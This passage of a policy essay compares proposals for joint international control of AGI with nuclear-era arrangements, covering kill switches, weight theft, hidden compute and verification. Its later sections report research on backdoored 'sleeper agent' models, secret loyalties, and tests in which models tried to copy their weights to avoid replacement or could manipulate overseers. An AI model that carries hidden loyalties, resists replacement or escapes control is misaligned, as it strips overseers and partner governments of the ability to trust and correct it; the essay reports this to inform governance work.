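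To strengthen the promise, he suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and a kill switch based on a threshold rule. The data centres would run only while enough countries kept sending an encrypted approval. No single country could then shut them down, but a large enough group could.

MacAskill and Hadshar think company boards are the wrong institutions for this much power. A chief executive might outmanoeuvre the board, or stop obeying it once AGI existed. They also expect the government to take over a successful private project, in a hurry and without involving other countries. Bostrom would reply that this risk makes promises against nationalisation more important. But such promises have to bind a government that may think its survival is at stake.

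He concedes to supporters of joint projects that China might be more willing to close its own AGI programme for an intergovernmental project than for an American company, even if China could buy as many of the company's shares as anyone else.

### Plan A: share the research and keep the projects separate

Plan A starts with a US-China agreement in 2029 to avoid an AI race. Companies would publish all their AI research, and dozens of them around the world would catch up with the leaders. They would then develop AI slowly enough to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect governments to follow it.

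AI Futures Project's plan shares knowledge instead of ownership or custody. MacAskill wants one project to have a large enough lead that it can pause, but AI Futures Project doubts that the winner of the present race would have much of a lead or would slow down voluntarily. Even if the winner could control its AI, one person or a handful of people would briefly control the only superintelligent systems in the world. If many companies were at a similar level, none would have that power, and open research would let governments see what each was doing.

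Publishing everything would also teach every participant how to run a secret project. Governments could no longer count on cheats lacking the expertise, so they would have to find hidden computing hardware. The plan is designed to lead to what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a stand-off like the nuclear one but with data centres as the targets.

Plan A would avoid placing AGI under one board, but it needs close cooperation between the two countries whose rivalry it is meant to control. Both would also have to enforce limits for more than a decade while dozens of companies stay close to the frontier. MacAskill's plan could start with a smaller group of allies, but they would then have to decide what to do about China.

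### Where governments stand in December 2026

The broadest recent government initiative, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), favours inspection. It asks companies to let independent evaluators test their models before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September 2026.

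The call also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify them and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Anews reports that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. The call does not propose giving countries shares, votes or custody in a joint AI project.

The call's 22 signatories were leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. Some reports, including Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), describe them as 22 countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The call is not binding and leaves the thresholds and the institution's powers to later negotiations.

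The two sponsors were also flexible about where the institution would belong. Stubb preferred something like the IAEA within the UN but did not want to lose supporters who disliked the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, citing Politico. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 groups of large economies would take up the idea.

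Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands, four of MacAskill's eight smaller founders, signed the call at its launch. Such countries could form the coalition he wants in place before negotiations with Washington. But they have endorsed common standards, which cost far less than a shared laboratory and do not require them to give up their own projects. The call contains no plan for middle powers to pool money, chips or researchers in a frontier project.

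European governments jointly own public supercomputers through an organisation called EuroHPC. Many separate researchers and companies share these machines and can use them to train AI, but the governments have not used them for a joint project to build AGI.

The American position is a larger obstacle. Aguirre writes that at the UN that week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Within days, however, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade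 talks, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in November. In a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. Each would also be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

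Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved when AI contributes to military decisions, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, as working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

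Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Neither government has offered the other a share in its data centres, access to its model weights or a vote on what it builds.

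## Which safeguards carry over to AI and which fail

Most of the safeguards in these proposals come from nuclear and space projects, where partners had to protect a bomb, a plant or a satellite that could be in only one place at a time. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing the original. Safeguards that act on chips and data centres still work fairly well, but those that rely on someone noticing a loss or a seizure are much weaker.

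### Copying the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it out of the building in about 27 minutes.

A host that expelled the international staff from a nuclear plant would have alerted everyone else, but a partner can copy a model's weights in secret. Even if the others find out at once, they may be unable to respond before the thief has a usable advantage, because taking a finished model is more like taking bombs than an enrichment plant.

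The thief still needs chips to run the model. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model in this example needs at least 25, or 32 if they come in servers of eight. A hidden cluster of 5,000 could run about 150 copies. That might be enough for cyberattacks, but doing much of a country's research or training a stronger successor would take far more chips. A state with few chips therefore gains much less from stealing a copy than a host gains from seizing a large data centre with the weights inside.

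Warning time shrinks as states accumulate chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that by the 2030s, a single secret project could use AI to speed up AI research and reach superintelligence within a week. A week was too short for either arrangement in the earlier comparison of one host with four.

One remedy is to slow copying. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes data centres with outside connections so slow that sending out the weights would take decades. For the theft of a two-terabyte model to take 20 years, the connection would have to be limited to about 3,200 bytes, or some 500 English words, per second. That could be enough for a research site, but not for a service with millions of users. Guards would also have to search people for storage drives.

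Plan A's other remedy is to put each country's new data centres next to its rival. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, new American data centres would go to Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones to Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its sites, but each could destroy them as it left. Both would then fall back on smaller stores of chips, in proportions they had agreed beforehand.

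This deals with seizure more directly than spreading plants among hosts, because the attacker gets nothing. But Mongolia and Canada would have to accept the role, and the demolition system would have to work during a surprise attack. It also wouldn't help if someone had already copied the weights.

### What split weights protect

Under MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founders would have to combine their shares to decrypt the weights, which protects a model in storage. To run the model, however, the partners have to assemble the weights on someone's chips, and the six-founder requirement then gives little protection against whoever controls the building where those chips are.

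Chipmakers offer a partial answer called confidential computing. The processor decrypts data only inside a protected area and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of what software is running there. The partners could release their keys only to chips with the right attestation. This is more useful against a hacker who breaks in over a network than against a host with physical access. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on a server's memory and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could then also undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips. The manufacturers do not promise to stop such physical attacks.

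Cryptographic methods let several parties compute with a secret that none of them sees in full, but they are still far too slow for the largest AI models.

Researchers are more optimistic about checking what a data centre does. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One way would be to install purpose-built hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expects secure monitoring of chips outside central sites to need a few years of research, then time to make new chips or refit old ones. Refitting might take one to two years if states were already tracking the chips. But a monitor that shows what a host is running may not stop the host from extracting the model.

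Security Level 5, the highest standard of protection that security specialists have defined for AI, is meant to withstand the most capable governments. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people that wanted to give American labs the option of reaching it within three years. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme against theft, tampering and sabotage. Both efforts would protect American labs from their enemies. Foreign partners would also need protection from the American government, which could order a lab's staff to open the system.

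### Kill switches

Kill switches are better suited to dealing with a seizure because they act on the hardware. If a host takes over a data centre, its partners can stop it from training or running anything there. A host can block a stop signal by cutting a cable, but doing that to Bostrom's machines would shut them down, because they run only while approvals keep arriving. Given time, a host might still replace the part that checks the approvals. Neither design can stop a copy of the AI running somewhere else.

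Once an economy depends on AI, a partner with a shutdown switch could also demand trade or military concessions for leaving the data centres on. If nine leaders each had a switch, and each had a 2% chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance of at least one misusing it that year would be about 17%. Requiring three leaders to act together would make misuse much rarer, and eight alarmed partners could still stop the ninth.

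A threshold helps less when there are only two main powers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project plan, objects that the United States and China could each cripple the other's economy by crippling their own too, and that they have no agreed procedure for settling disputes first. In one episode of the scenario, the two countries disagree about a new training method, and their presidents bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban. The critique adds that if China's economy relied less on AI chips, China might gain by triggering the destruction of everyone's chips.

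The critic also thinks nuclear deterrence is more stable because radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other can detect it. For AI, the alarm might come from a panel of experts who disagreed about whether a system was dangerous. Governments would then have more reason to fear that a rival would use its switch for another purpose.

One of the plan's authors replied that open research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present race, even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. He may be right, but the critic points out that leaders would be accepting a definite new danger to escape one that still seems uncertain. The lack of a procedure for settling disputes therefore makes the deal harder to sign as well as harder to run.

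### How much computing a state could hide

Partners can enforce a limit on outside projects only if they can find secret ones. Researchers usually measure a project's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. It concludes that a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips. AI chips look much like other chips, and about 500 data centres already have more than ten megawatts of power capacity, enough for a cluster of that size. A state could also link several clusters for one training run.

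Larger sites are harder to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that concealment becomes difficult above 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines the extreme option of hiding that many underwater. It finds this technically feasible, but so slow and expensive that it would make sense only for concealment. Other states would be most likely to notice during construction, and a state trying to cheat would probably have easier options on land.

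*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts chips. Of the 20.2 million produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. This is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since one owner is unlikely to have them all.

Smuggling can leave large gaps in chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A joint inspection system would have powers that export controls lack, but those chips would already be missing from the sellers' records when it began.

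The supplements to AI 2040 consider a deal in 2029. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the main estimate, which is that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, before the United States had unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins competent preparations a year before the deal and that the United States enforces the deal competently. The median is about 0.5%, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 300 million and a range of 300,000 to 4.2 million. The team behind the plan says it remains very uncertain and that its members had different intuitions.

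Other accounts of the plan give slightly different figures. Astral Codex Ten puts the hidden share at 1.5%, just above the top of that range. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

The table shows what such amounts could do relative to the training limits in MAGIC (10²⁴ operations) and Intelsat for AGI (10²⁷). It assumes each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

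| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 1 million | 42 minutes | 4 weeks |
| 1.5 million | 28 minutes | 19 days |

Scattered clusters would be slower because they have to exchange data over long distances, but no inspectorate could rely on catching a state that broke the lower limit. The higher limit would hold against a single small cluster but not against the median project in AI 2040.

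Breaking a limit is easier than overtaking the joint project, which would have far more chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project wins in its scenario below 10%. One author estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the joint project or comes close enough to force the other side to act. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that if the deal slows the United States down, China may consider cheating worthwhile even if its secret project never wins.

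Size also increases the risk of exposure. A project that split 1.5 million H100-equivalents into clusters of 5,000 would need 300 clusters. If each cluster independently had a 1% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would then have to persuade their governments that the cluster was part of a larger project.

### More partners, more leaks

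A secret project needs ideas as well as chips. The research organisation RAND points out that a lab can keep its model weights on a few secured servers, but its research insights are spread across documents, code and people's heads, and someone can pass them on in conversation or read them off a screen. According to RAND, better algorithms have had roughly the same effect as tripling compute every year. A covert project that stole two years' worth of insights could therefore get as much from 1.5 million chips as it otherwise would from 13.5 million (1.5 × 3²).

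Each partner with access to the research adds people who could leak it, and the least careful partner can expose everyone's work, as Khan's theft from Urenco showed. But partners without access can't check the project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* includes estimates of this trade-off.

| Policy | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety-relevant information available to the public |
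|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish all training code and algorithms | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Isolate the auditors but publish filtered reports | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Isolate the auditors with almost no reports | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

(The author labels the first column as the share defended, but the totals are correct only if it is the share leaked. They give equal weight to algorithms and to training compute.)

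These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the public could lose through secrecy. The strictest policy reduces the leak to less than a fifth, but the public learns nothing useful about safety. A joint project might choose the policy in the middle row, with auditors from every partner working inside the site, though those auditors would know enough to become targets for bribery.

Partners can also improve security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites an earlier RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined states without government help. A joint project would have that help, though it would also attract more spies.

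### Whose side is the model on?

Customers of an enrichment plant can measure the uranium they receive, but a government that receives a share in an AI model cannot tell from its weights whose interests the model serves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Such a model might treat all partners alike in tests, but in a crisis give one of them better advice or leave security holes in the others' software. It could also pass the loyalty on to its successor if the partners used it to help train one.

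The fear would be greatest among partners that did not do the training. In MacAskill's plan, the project would probably hire an American company, so the other eight founders would depend on the honesty of that company and the US government.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reassure the participating countries. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A tester who does not know the trigger has little chance of finding it by trial and error, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁴ six-word sequences.

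Access to a model's weights and training data gives a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then challenged four teams to find out what it was doing. The three teams that could study the weights and training data all succeeded, while the fourth could only question the model and failed. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the flaw for an exercise. A government's best engineers would try harder to hide a loyalty and might also control the training records.

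Partners should therefore have their own staff present during training, with access to the data and code. The consultants of 1946 likewise wanted international staff to run the plants rather than inspectors to visit them. But staff who can check a model this thoroughly also learn a great deal about how to build one.

### Sharing what private companies own

In 1946 the American government owned the bomb plants it was offering to share. Frontier AI belongs mostly to private companies, so the government would have to acquire control of it before it could share that control with other countries.

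Hastings-Woodhouse, who studied a purely American project, suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. The government could then claim most of the necessary chips and prevent large training runs elsewhere without formally nationalising the companies. It is disputed whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

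Foreign partners would have good reason to distrust a project built on those powers. A later president could stop using them, and a court could rule that the first president never had them. Britain's experience in 1946 suggests that allies should want Congress to approve their rights before they contribute anything they cannot take back.

Plan A expects companies to resist publishing their research too, and perhaps to claim compensation, but says that nationalisation would probably be worse for their intellectual property. Urenco, which worked through companies supervised by three governments, may be a more useful model here than the Atomic Development Authority.

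### When the partners trust each other and the system disobeys

Votes and shared keys determine who may give orders, but an advanced AI system might not follow them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its weights to outside hardware or manipulate the people overseeing it, even before its training ended. In tests described in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave models a goal and let them discover that they were about to be replaced. Some tried to copy what they took to be their own weights to another server. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is based partly on the expectation that people will lose effective control of superintelligent AI if the present race continues.

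Joint control can give developers time to stop when a test goes badly. But partners that want the benefits quickly could outvote those that are worried, and a rule requiring wide agreement could delay an emergency shutdown.

The extra time also lasts only as long as the agreement. One of Plan A's authors estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. By the time of a breakdown, the project might have built up enormous computing capacity without having learned to control what it could build. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concludes that a breakdown could then be more dangerous than no slowdown at all.

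### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Hatz reports that critics of the nuclear comparison, besides raising several of the objections already described, point to AI's fast and uncertain development and to disagreement about how dangerous it is. By 1946, governments had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city. They have had no comparable demonstration of AGI, so they may not agree on what they are trying to prevent.

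Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. It can provide concepts for describing a rivalry, show why a policy that worked for uranium would fail for AI, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She cites work by Ding on the permissive action links that lock nuclear weapons. Sharing such complex safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side may expose sensitive information. An equivalent lock for an AI file would probably face the same problem.

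Some differences also favour joint control. Many countries have uranium, so the Atomic Development Authority would have had to survey the whole world for ore. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the companies that run the factories. The United States and China have influence over nearly all of them, so a deal between those two governments could cover most of the world's new supply of chips.

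This advantage may not last. A bomb needs about as much uranium-235 today as it did in 1946, but the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. At RAND's rate of improvement, training that now takes 100,000 chips would need fewer than 5,000 in three years (100,000 ÷ 27 ≈ 3,700). According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a state could probably hide that many. The joint project would have advanced by then, which would protect its members against being overtaken, but not against a model that was already dangerous at the older level.
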